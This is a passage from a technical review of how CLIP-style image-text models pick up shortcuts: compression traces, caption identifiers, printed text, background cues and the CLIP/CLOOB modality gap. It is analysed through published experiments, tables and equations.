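| random image changes | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| linear layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Together the remedies removed most of the distraction from compression and over half of that from cameras, but they lowered object accuracy by 1.7 points. The probes still detected both kinds of trace, with accuracy above the chance levels of about 17% and 11%.

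Training the layer on compression also reduced sensitivity to other processing and to cameras. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on visible cues, in which suppressing one cue made models rely more on others. They also applied the layer to published CLIP, SigLIP, ConvNeXt and DINO models, where sensitivity was consistently lower and object accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

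A new linear classifier can undo an invertible linear layer and recover everything that was linearly readable before it. The drop in probe accuracy therefore means that the layer either removed some directions completely or shrank them so much that the probe's training failed to use them. Shrinking is enough to help a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, because a smaller component contributes less to similarity, but another readout could scale the component up again.

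Ramos and colleagues had already tested random image changes by training CLIP-style models on about 15 million Flickr pictures. The changes greatly reduced traces of file processing and their influence on recognition, but they reduced camera traces less, and not as consistently. Similarly, blur alone had a clear effect on processing traces in Stojnić and colleagues' ResNet-50 but little effect on camera traces.

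#### Results on shifted test sets

If a model relies on traces that predict the class only in its training data, reducing that reliance should improve its performance on other data. Stojnić and colleagues tested this on three ImageNet variants: the sketches and corrupted photographs described earlier, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons.

| Test set | Ordinary training (%) | With colour jitter, greyscale and blur (%) |
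|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 26.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 44.2 | 45.0 |

These gains don't isolate the effect of removing camera and file traces. The sketches are black and white, so training on greyscale pictures should help a model recognise them regardless of how it handles compression. The smallest gain was on ImageNet-C, which does contain blur and compression artefacts.

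The linear layer is a better test because its training varied only JPEG settings. It improved accuracy on the shifted test sets in many cases, most of all for the models most sensitive to metadata, including image-text models. It sometimes lowered accuracy for less sensitive models such as DINOv2, probably because DINOv2 has little of the trace to remove and the layer removes useful information instead.

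#### When the trace is useful

Sensitivity to fine pixel patterns can also help detect generated images. Stojnić and colleagues gave each test picture the label of its nearest stored example, real or generated. The model trained on the original ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average, and the models trained with strong compression correlations did noticeably better. For pictures from the generator ProGAN, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 71.4% at $p=50\%$. These are weak detectors, but the improvement supports the idea that CLIP's known usefulness for this task comes partly from its sensitivity to traces. Removing this sensitivity could therefore make an encoder worse at forensic work.

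### Identifiers that solve the whole task

A compression setting only makes some captions more likely than others. But the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues added to images and captions identified each image's caption, so a model could match every pair without learning anything about the scene.

They also varied how informative the numbers were by drawing them at random from about $2^n$ possibilities. Each additional bit roughly halves the number of captions in a batch that share the picture's number. When every pair had the same number, CLIP's retrieval didn't change. As $n$ grew, both CLIP and the smaller model, VSE++, did worse on test data without numbers. This gradual decline resembles the effect of raising $p$, though here the cue can eventually replace content altogether.

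Bleeker and colleagues tried two existing remedies. Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which a decoder reconstructs a separate language model's representation of the caption from the caption's embedding. Implicit feature modification alters the features that currently separate correct pairs from incorrect ones, so the model has to find others. The table shows the percentage of images whose top-ranked caption was correct, on test data without numbers.

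| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With latent target decoding | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP, COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| VSE++, COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The remedies helped CLIP but left it far below its results without numbers, and only latent target decoding helped VSE++. The gains were probably limited because the decoding task keeps content in the caption embedding but does not directly constrain the image encoder. If the number is enough to match each pair, training does little to make the image encoder extract other content. Implicit feature modification may work for CLIP because pretraining gave it other features to use, which VSE++ lacked because it was trained from scratch.

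Bleeker and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that, when an image has several captions, contrastive training never produces an image embedding that contains everything the captions describe. Their argument assumes that training on one caption discards whatever the image shares only with the others. The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, because the loss doesn't explicitly penalize keeping extra information. The experiments are stronger evidence that an easy cue can crowd out content, but they don't show how much effect a cue as weak as a typical camera setting would have.

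### Words printed in images

Printed words are a counterpart to these identifiers, since web captions often repeat them. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* reports that about 55% of LAION-2B's images contain detectable text. In roughly 60% of those images, the caption repeats at least one printed word. Across the dataset, about 15% of caption words also appear in the image, or 30% allowing for small text-recognition errors.

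The researchers trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on different selections of 3 million LAION pairs to find out what models learn from these captions.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| random selection | 20.4 |
| no printed text | 22.8 |
| printed text in every image | 7.1 |
| printed text, but no words shared with the caption | 19.3 |
| at least 30% of the caption's words printed in the image | 3.1 |
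| all of the caption's words printed in the image | 1.2 |

Text printed in an image did little harm when the caption didn't repeat it. The numbers that Bleeker and colleagues added were similarly harmless when they appeared only on the images. Accuracy collapsed when the same words appeared in both the image and the caption, so that a model could match the pair by reading alone. Some of the collapse may have another cause, because a caption made up entirely of words printed in the image may be a book title or a slogan, which teaches a model little about objects even if the model ignores the print.

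Filtering the data with CLIP can make the bias worse. LAION-2B kept only pairs whose CLIP similarity was at least 0.28. Erasing the text from images lowered average similarity from 0.336 to 0.297, but erasing areas marked by other images' text masks lowered it only to 0.326. Printed text that matches the caption therefore helps a pair pass the filter.

Image-text similarity can even be higher for worse training data. The researchers selected pairs whose similarity fell by at least 0.3 without the text in the image. These pairs had an average similarity of 0.376, but a model trained on them reached only 0.9% on ImageNet. Pairs whose similarity rose without the text had a lower average, 0.319, yet a model trained on them reached 18.1%.

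OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, also responds more strongly to pictures of isolated words than OpenAI's model does (average image-text similarity of 0.368 versus 0.317). This is consistent with the filter passing one model's bias to the next, though their training data also differed in other ways.

As a remedy, the researchers trained a new CLIP model on 107 million LAION pairs without detected text. Its similarity score for pictures of isolated words fell to 0.163. The new model reached 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, but it had about a quarter as much training data, so the difference doesn't measure the filter's effect on accuracy.

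Another experiment shows more directly that removing printed text from the training data also weakens a skill that some searches need. The researchers trained BLIP, an image-text model that can also write captions, on equal numbers of pairs with and without printed text. Leaving out the text improved text-to-image retrieval on COCO from 42.9% to 50.0%, but reduced it from 70.1% to 31.8% on TextCaps, where captions require reading.

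More recent work changes the trained model rather than the training data. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of the attention components that carry printed words, without retraining. This made CLIP less likely to misclassify an object because of an irrelevant word on it and helped larger vision-language models answer questions about such pictures. The same team's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports improvements of up to 46.9% across five CLIP variants and four tests with misleading text, while general image recognition lost at most 1% in accuracy. The small loss suggests that CLIP's reading and object recognition depend on partly separate components, even though CLIP learned both from the same images and captions.

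## Comparing embedding geometry on familiar and unfamiliar data

An embedding space can change shape when the data comes from outside the training source. Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim (2024), in *Topological Perspectives on Optimal Multimodal Embedding Spaces*, looked for such a change in CLIP and in CLOOB, a variant of CLIP with a different training loss. A linear classifier often failed to tell CLOOB's image embeddings from its text embeddings on pairs from the training source, but almost always succeeded on the captioned photographs of MS COCO. They conjecture that CLOOB responds to some signal other than modality. But a change in the spread of the embeddings would give the same accuracies, and we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

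### How CLOOB differs from CLIP

Fürst, Rumetshofer and colleagues (2021), in *CLOOB*, replaced CLIP's InfoNCE loss with InfoLOOB, which leaves the right match out of the denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LOOB}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j\neq i} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j\neq i} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

For the beach photo in the invented table of three photographs, at a scale of 10, InfoNCE divides the right caption's 16.4 by 22.0, the total for all three captions, to get a probability of 0.75. InfoLOOB divides 16.4 by 5.5, the total for the two wrong captions. The result, 3.0, isn't a probability, and it can grow without limit as the right caption's score increases relative to the others.

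Fürst and colleagues show that the gradient of each InfoNCE term is the InfoLOOB gradient multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct match. For the beach photo, this factor is 0.25 at a scale of 10 and about one ten-millionth at a scale of 100. InfoNCE therefore almost stops adjusting pairs that the model already matches confidently, while InfoLOOB keeps adjusting them.

Adding the same amount to every similarity changes neither InfoNCE nor InfoLOOB, so InfoLOOB doesn't penalise a modality gap directly. It could still shrink one because every embedding has length 1. A coordinate shared by all images, or by all texts, therefore lowers the effective scale from $t$ to $t\rho$, as calculated earlier. When the right caption has the highest similarity, InfoLOOB keeps falling as the effective scale rises, which favours shared coordinates of zero because they maximise $\rho$.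 InfoNCE creates the same incentive, but the factor $1-p$ weakens it as $p$ approaches 1. Neither paper tests this explanation.

A smaller gap in CLOOB may come partly from its higher temperature, not only from the form of its loss. Fürst and colleagues fixed CLOOB's scale at 30, a temperature of 0.033, because learning the scale worked badly with InfoLOOB. CLIP's final temperature was 0.01. Raising the temperature shrank the gap in experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Mager and colleagues.

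CLOOB also adds a retrieval step based on a modern Hopfield network, a memory that stores vectors and returns a weighted average of those most similar to a query. By default, it stores the current training batch. A caption $y_i$ that retrieves from the batch's images becomes

$$\sum_j \frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot y_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot y_i}}\;x_j$$

rescaled to length 1. With $\beta = 8$, one of the values that Fürst and colleagues used, "a dog on a sofa" turns into a mixture of 59% sofa photo, 27% bicycle photo and 14% beach photo. The loss compares this mixture with the one that the sofa photo retrieves from the same images. In the other half of the loss, the image and the caption both retrieve from the batch's texts.

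Fürst and colleagues intended retrieval to strengthen features that often occur together and average out accidental ones. Retrieval also keeps the modality gap from affecting the loss. An offset shared by all texts cancels in the weights above, and both mixtures consist of images, so they lie on the same side of the gap.

In their experiments, CLOOB usually classified images more accurately than CLIP. After training on Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.9 million image-text pairs, CLOOB correctly classified 24.0% of ImageNet's photographs without labelled examples, compared with 20.3% for CLIP.

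### Choosing a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset

Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim compared a CLIP model and a CLOOB model that share an image architecture (ViT-B/16) and training data (LAION-400M). OpenAI's original CLIP gave similar results, but its training data are private.

Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim credit the CLOOB model to Fürst and colleagues, whose paper covers only Conceptual Captions and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. Fürst and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources for a comparison at the scale of CLIP's 400 million pairs. Public CLOOB models trained on LAION-400M exist. Ecosyste.ms' *CLOOB Conditioned Latent Diffusion*, a copy of the documentation for an image generator, links to one trained for 16 epochs and mentions another trained for 32. Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim don't say which CLOOB model they used.

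For familiar data, they took pairs from LAION's later two-billion-pair release, which came from the same source, and removed those already in LAION-400M. This is a sensible choice because the pairs are new to the models but were collected and filtered like the training data.

COCO's training set served as the unfamiliar data. Inspection of the 500 closest matches that CLIP found for it in LAION-400M revealed one repeated image and no repeated text. COCO examples were also consistently less similar to their nearest training examples than the new LAION pairs were.

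The inspection shows that copies are rare. The similarities are weaker evidence because, like the LAION-C distances, they come from CLIP embeddings. COCO also differs from LAION in several ways. Annotators wrote COCO's captions as plain descriptions of everyday scenes, whereas LAION's come from web pages and may be product names or headlines. A difference in embedding geometry between the datasets could therefore come from writing style and have little to do with whether the models had trained on similar data.

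### Separability on LAION and COCO

Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim measured separability with a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two groups by a wide margin while allowing some errors.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | CLIP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| LAION | CLOOB | 75.2 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| COCO | CLIP | 100 | 100 | 100 |
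| COCO | CLOOB | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

CLOOB's precision and recall on LAION are consistent with nearly equal numbers of images and texts, with errors on about 20% of one modality and 29% of the other. Its precision and recall on COCO are incompatible with five captions per image, so unequal numbers of images and texts don't explain the rise from 75.2% to 99.6%.

CLIP's first two principal components alone separated the modalities with 98% accuracy, while CLOOB's were much less effective. Together with the 99.6% result, this suggests that CLOOB's COCO embeddings encode modality even if it isn't their dominant signal.

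The UMAP plots can hide a gap between modalities that a linear classifier detects. They show CLIP's images and texts as separate clusters and CLOOB's as intermingled, on both COCO and LAION, but a linear classifier separates CLOOB's COCO embeddings almost perfectly. This is possible because UMAP depends on which points are neighbours. For example, if the centroids are 0.1 apart and each modality has a total variance of 0.5, the average squared distance is 1.00 between two random images and 1.01 between a random image and a random text, so the gap barely affects which points are neighbours. A linear classifier still reaches 99.6% accuracy if the embeddings' standard deviation along the gap is only 0.019.

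Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim used an ablation to try to find which part of CLOOB shrinks the gap. They took four smaller ResNet-50 models from Fürst and colleagues, trained with InfoNCE or InfoLOOB, each with and without Hopfield retrieval, and plotted 5,000 COCO pairs for each model. InfoLOOB without retrieval seemed to reduce the separation, while InfoNCE with retrieval seemed to preserve it. This agrees with the calculations above, where InfoLOOB keeps an incentive to shrink shared coordinates and retrieval hides the gap. But the evidence is limited because it consists of plots and similarity distributions, without classifier accuracies, and the plots for the larger CLOOB show that modalities can look mixed and still be linearly separable.

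Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim also tested whether modalities separate only because images and texts need different kinds of encoder. They used CARP, a CLIP-like model that matches stories with critiques and uses the same kind of text encoder for both. A linear classifier distinguished its story embeddings from its critique embeddings with 98.9% accuracy. Two groups can therefore separate without different architectures, but stories and critiques also differ in style and content, which almost any good text encoder would capture. The result is more useful as a warning about COCO, since a consistent writing style can make a group of texts easy to recognise.

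### A smaller gap and worse retrieval

Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim predicted that CLIP would retrieve better across modalities despite its larger gap, because it aligns individual pairs more closely. The table gives the percentage of queries whose correct match ranked first or in the top five.

| Query and result | Dataset | CLIP, first | CLOOB, first | CLIP, top five | CLOOB, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
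| text to image | LAION | 95.0 | 89.1 | 99.1 | 95.6 |
| text to image | COCO | 37.1 | 29.6 | 63.5 | 54.0 |
| image to text | LAION | 95.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 95.3 |
| image to text | COCO | 38.7 | 31.0 | 65.3 | 56.8 |

CLIP did better at retrieval in every comparison. Its lead in first-place results was 5.9 and 7.4 points on LAION, where the models differed greatly in separability, and 7.5 and 7.7 points on COCO, where they hardly differed. The difference in retrieval therefore doesn't track separability, as expected, because all the candidates for a query have the same modality. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* makes a similar point about classification, where reducing the average gap can still worsen the order of the class scores.

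The documentation on Ecosyste.ms gives a similarity of about 0.9 for matched image and text embeddings in CLOOB, without naming a dataset. If matched pairs have an average similarity of $s$, the distance between the image and text centroids can't exceed $\sqrt{2-2s}$, which is 0.45 for $s = 0.9$. But retrieval depends on how much more similar the correct match is than the incorrect ones. Fürst and colleagues found that Hopfield retrieval raises the similarity of mismatched pairs as well as matched ones, so 0.9 may be weaker evidence of good retrieval than it seems.

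Both models did much worse on COCO than on LAION, but unfamiliar data may explain only part of the drop. LAION's pairs had passed a CLIP similarity filter, which removes many pairs that are hard to match. COCO contains many similar scenes, and a caption such as "a man riding a wave" can fit dozens of photographs. The number of candidates also affects the scores, and Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim don't report it.

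One study of CLIP and CLOOB argues that the local dimension of the embeddings predicts retrieval better than the global dimension does. It measures local dimension by grouping the embeddings into clusters and checking how widely each cluster's variation is spread across directions. Clusters that varied in more directions had higher retrieval accuracy. The relation was similar for both models on LAION but different on COCO, so local dimension can't be used as a fixed measure across datasets. The correlation may also reflect the data, because a cluster of near-identical product photos would vary in few directions and make the right match hard to pick out under any model.

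### Another signal, or a different ratio of gap to spread?

Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim expected a model to produce better representations on familiar data. They regard CLOOB's mixing of modalities on LAION as superficial. They think its near-perfect separation of modalities on COCO suggests that the model may focus on a signal beyond modality, but they don't name such a signal or test for one. The classifier used modality labels, so its 99.6% accuracy shows only that modality became easier to predict from the embeddings.

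A simple model of the classifier shows what must have changed. Suppose there are equal numbers of images and texts, and their coordinates along the classifier's axis follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If the means are $d$ apart, the best threshold is halfway between them, and the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 75.2% requires $d/\sigma = 1.36$, and 99.6% requires $d/\sigma = 5.30$. The ratio must therefore be 3.9 times larger on COCO.

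Accuracy depends only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, so the gap could be wider, the standard deviation smaller, or both. With a gap of 0.10 on both datasets, the standard deviation would have to fall from 0.073 to 0.019. With a standard deviation of 0.05 on both, the gap would have to grow from 0.07 to 0.27. A wider gap would fit the idea that training brought images and texts together only for inputs like those in LAION, whereas a smaller standard deviation would not require any failure of alignment.

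The same calculation weakens the contrast with CLIP. CLIP's 99.9% accuracy on LAION corresponds to a ratio of about 6.2. If that ratio also became 3.9 times larger on COCO, it would reach about 24, and accuracy would rise only from 99.9% to 100%, which matches the table. COCO could therefore have affected both models in the same way, with CLIP's accuracy already too close to 100% for the effect to be visible.

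#### Could uniform captions narrow the spread?

For vectors of length 1, the total variance of a group is one minus the average similarity between its members, so a group of similar texts has low variance. In *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), CLIP's embeddings of different image-generation prompts had similarities of 0.70 to 0.90, which corresponds to a total variance of 0.10 to 0.30. Short prompts are probably more uniform than COCO captions, but the comparison shows how much the choice of texts can affect the variance.

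In the one-dimensional model, however, uniform captions can't explain the whole change. If the gap and the images' spread stay as they were on LAION and every caption has the same coordinate, a threshold just beside that coordinate classifies every text correctly, but 8.7% of the images still fall on the wrong side. The accuracy is then 95.7%. To reach 99.6%, the images would also have to spread less, or the gap would have to grow.

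COCO's images may well spread less along this axis because they are photographs of everyday scenes, while LAION also contains logos, posters and book covers. A book cover is largely words, so CLOOB might place an image of one close to ordinary text. Running the classifier separately on LAION images with and without printed words would test this.

Real embeddings have many dimensions. If the variation is independent across axes and equal for both modalities, the squared ratios sum across the axes. The numbers in this example are invented.

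| | Gap, axis A | Spread, axis A | Gap, axis B | Spread, axis B | Combined ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| unfamiliar data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5.10 | 99.5% |

The centroid distance is the same in both rows, and axis B accounts for only about 1% of the variance on these two axes, but accuracy rises from 76.0% to 99.5% because a tiny difference on axis B has become reliable. Captions in a uniform style could have this effect on their own if the images already hardly varied along axis B. One could call the style along axis B another signal, so a version of Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim's conjecture might be right. But that signal would come from the test data, and a classifier's ability to find it doesn't show that CLOOB relies on it.

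### What the paper leaves unclear

Several missing details affect how to interpret the result:

- **The classifier's training data.** The table's caption mentions training on LAION and evaluation on LAION and COCO. The training could be that of the embedding models or of the classifier. The number of examples and the held-out split are also missing.
- **The human raters.** A figure caption claims that, according to human raters, CLOOB's similarities correlate with similarity in meaning and CLIP's don't. It doesn't say who the raters were, how many there were, what they judged or how strong the correlation was.
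- **Retrieval within a modality.** Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim say that CLOOB beats CLIP at this task, but the figure they cite shows similarities between images and texts.
- **The embeddings themselves.** They don't say whether they took CLOOB's embeddings before or after Hopfield retrieval. After retrieval from a shared memory, an image and a text are both mixtures of the same stored vectors, which would shrink the gap by construction.

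The meaning of the 99.6% depends most on the classifier's training data. If Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim trained the classifier on LAION and applied it unchanged to COCO, the result would be evidence against a new signal, because the same direction that separates the modalities weakly on LAION would separate them almost perfectly on COCO. If they trained a new classifier on COCO, it could have found a direction that didn't help separate the modalities on LAION. For comparison, *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) reports training its modality classifier on 80% of the data.

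### A better comparison

A better experiment would fit a direction and a threshold on one part of the LAION data, test them on another, and then apply them to COCO in three ways.

| LAION direction and threshold | LAION direction, new threshold | New direction and threshold | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high accuracy | high | high | the LAION direction also separates COCO |
| low | high | high | same direction, but both modalities have shifted along it |
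| low | low | high | COCO separates along a different direction |

Only the last row would suggest a signal specific to COCO. The middle row matters because a threshold set on LAION can fail when image and text embeddings shift together. If all COCO embeddings move 0.2 along the axis, that threshold might label everything as text even though the gap between images and text is unchanged.

Along each direction, the researchers should report the gap, the standard deviations of the images and of the texts, and the accuracy. This would show whether a ratio rose because the gap grew or because the spread shrank. They should also give the full centroid distance. Dhimoïla and colleagues similarly give separate figures for the length of the mean difference, the accuracy of a linear probe and two other measures when they compare ways of removing the gap. One figure isn't enough because, when Fahim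 and colleagues trained CLIP under ideal conditions from a start with no gap, the centroid distance rose only slightly but the modalities became perfectly separable.

To distinguish the effect of unfamiliar images from that of an unfamiliar caption style, one could caption each LAION and COCO image twice, once in the style of web text and once in plain sentences like COCO's. The style is responsible if CLOOB separates the modalities well whenever the captions are plain sentences, regardless of the images, and the images are responsible if it does so only for COCO's. The same person or program should rewrite all the captions, even those already in the right style, because rewriting leaves its own traces. It would also help to match the subjects, for instance by choosing LAION photographs of the same kinds of scene as COCO's.

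Equal sample sizes matter for the gap as well as for the classifier. With $n$ images and $n$ texts, random error in the two means inflates the squared centroid distance on average by

$$\frac{V_{\text{img}}+V_{\text{txt}}}{n}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the two modalities' total variances. If both variances are 0.5 and the true distance is 0.10, a sample of 100 gives a distance of about 0.14, while a sample of 5,000 gives 0.101. Comparing a small dataset with a large one could therefore create an apparent change in the gap. Small samples also make it easier for a classifier with 512 inputs to fit accidents, so each dataset should supply the same number of training examples and each image only one caption. Repeating the measurement on several random samples would show how much the figures vary.

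One outside dataset is too few, because an effect can change direction between datasets. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a learned matrix applied to CLIP's text embeddings reduced the centroid distance on COCO, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE but slightly increased it on CLEVR. Results from COCO alone would have suggested that the matrix reduces the gap in general. Testing CLOOB on several outside datasets that differ from LAION in different ways would show whether its gap depends on familiarity or on something peculiar to COCO. Training each model several times would also help, since a single CLIP and a single CLOOB can differ by chance.

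### How stable is the modality direction?

Sharma and Saxena carried out part of this programme for CLIP and SigLIP. They made 63 comparisons of the modality direction between datasets, probably covering all 21 pairs of their seven datasets for each of three encoders. Of these comparisons, 62 met their stability criterion and one fell below its lower bound. The datasets include satellite images (EuroSAT), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday photographs (COCO and Flickr30k), so the direction remains stable across large changes in subject.

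CLIP is therefore unlikely to have a new modality direction on COCO. If the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, for example, the image and text means on the new dataset would still be 97% as far apart along the old direction as along the new one. A classifier fitted on the old dataset would probably work on the new one, unless the embeddings shifted past its threshold or spread out much more along the old direction.

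The finding is only about direction, so the gap and the spread may still change between datasets. It also doesn't show that the direction is stable on out-of-distribution data, because the training data for OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP are private. The finding may not extend to CLOOB either. Sharma and Saxena estimate the direction as the first principal component, which works for CLIP and SigLIP because modality dominates their embeddings. In CLOOB's LAION embeddings, the first component might instead reflect the pictures' subject or style, and it could change between datasets even if the difference between images and texts kept the same direction. A fair test on CLOOB would compare the centroid differences directly.

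## Testing predictions when the correlation changes

Even if a direction is stable across datasets and a classifier can read it perfectly, the model's answers might not depend on it. Researchers can test whether they do by changing the suspected cue while keeping the content of the inputs fixed. They then compare accuracy when the cue agrees with the right answer (as it did in training), when it is independent of the answer, and when it contradicts the answer.

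### Reading the results by group

In the earlier wildlife survey, the training photographs of wolves came mostly from trail cameras with one compression setting. If the husky photographs came mostly from phones with another setting, a test set of 1,000 photographs collected the same way might give these invented results.

| Animal | File setting | Cue and label | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
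|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | trail camera | agree | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| husky | phone | agree | 450 | 432 | 96% |
| wolf | phone | contradict | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| husky | trail camera | contradict | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The average accuracy is as high as 93.3% because nine in ten of the test photographs repeat the training correlation. Accuracy is 97% where the setting agrees with the animal and 60% where it contradicts it. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. Here it is 50%, for trail-camera huskies, and it doesn't depend on how many of them the test set contains.

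With equal numbers in all four groups, the setting would be independent of the animal and accuracy would be 78.5%. With only two settings, this is just the midpoint between 97% and 60%. A neutral setting, one that was equally common for both animals in training, is more informative. If the model scored 95% with it, the cue would raise accuracy by 2 points when it matches the animal and lower it by 35 when it doesn't.

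The groups in the table contain different photographs, so the trail-camera huskies might be harder to classify, perhaps because the cameras took them at night. Re-saving all 1,000 photographs with each setting removes this problem because every setting is tested on the same photographs. It also lets researchers count the answers that change, which accuracy can hide. If re-saving turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though 60 answers changed.

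Worst-group accuracy can be low even without a shortcut. One class may be hard under every setting, and small groups make the measurement noisy. With 50 photographs in a group, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the lowest of many such groups will often be low by chance.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports results for OpenAI's CLIP on each of the four groups in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds.

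| | On water (%) | On land (%) |
|---|---|---|
| waterbirds | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| landbirds | 90.5 | 99.1 |

The model does better on each kind of bird when the background is the usual one, by 18.2 and 8.6 points, as one would expect from a background shortcut. If land backgrounds were just harder, the scores in both rows would fall from left to right.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Birds pasted onto backgrounds look artificial, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a benchmark from ordinary photographs. They chose many ImageNet animals, downloaded the latest 300 to 800 iNaturalist pictures of each, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, pictures with the highest-accuracy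 background became the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the hard group.

The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The table gives overall results for some of the models tested. In names such as ViT-B/32, the letter after the hyphen indicates the size of the network, and the number is the width in pixels of the image patches it reads.

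| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (filtered) | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| supervised ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
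| supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Some sets of photographs are harder than others for reasons unrelated to background, so choosing a model's best and worst sets guarantees a gap. For that reason, Wang and colleagues leave this architecture and LAION-400M out of their analysis of scale. The other models weren't used to choose the sets and also did worse on the hard group, so the difference isn't limited to one network.

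Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these cues. But they chose the groups by a CLIP model's failures, which favours the ImageNet models. The difference is also modest between models that do equally well on the easy group. At about 85% accuracy on that group, CLIP drops 14 to 15 points and the supervised ViT-B/16 drops 10. At about 89%, the drops are 9.4 and 7.7 points.

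Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the accuracy drop shrank with network size, from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest model. More data of the same kind did little for ViT-B/16, whose drop was 20.9 points with LAION-400M and 20.0 with LAION-2B. Stricter filtering helped more. A drop in points can understate the loss for a model whose accuracy was already low. LLaVA-1.5, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model, fell by only 10 points, from 40.1% to 30.1%, but lost about a quarter of its correct answers.

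The same team also proved that a simplified CLIP, with linear encoders, one object feature and one background feature, gets at least about half of cases wrong when the background contradicts the label. The proof assumes that the background nearly always matches the label in training and gives a stronger signal than the object. It shows that the contrastive loss does not prevent a model from relying on such a cue, but not how often real photographs meet these conditions.

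An experiment with coloured backgrounds supports the theory. Each of nine classes had its own colour in 80% of its training images, and the test images used the other classes' colours. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss was no more robust than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, even when the captions named the background colour.

#### Are the hard photographs just harder?

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut the animals out of the CounterAnimal photographs and placed them on a grey background. With a CLIP ViT-L/14, this reduced the gap between the easy and hard groups from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so by this measure the original background accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest may come from animals that are partly hidden or in odd poses, although an imperfect cut-out can also leave some background behind.

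The reported change for AlphaCLIP is even smaller, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP receives the animal's outline as an extra channel and still sees the background.

For each picture, Rubinstein and colleagues also chose the segment for which the model gave the correct label the highest probability, which inflates accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.6% to 96.0% with this method, but only to 86.8% when they chose segments without using the labels. On CounterAnimal, the gap was 8.8 points without the labels, and using them hardly changed it, so their objection still holds.

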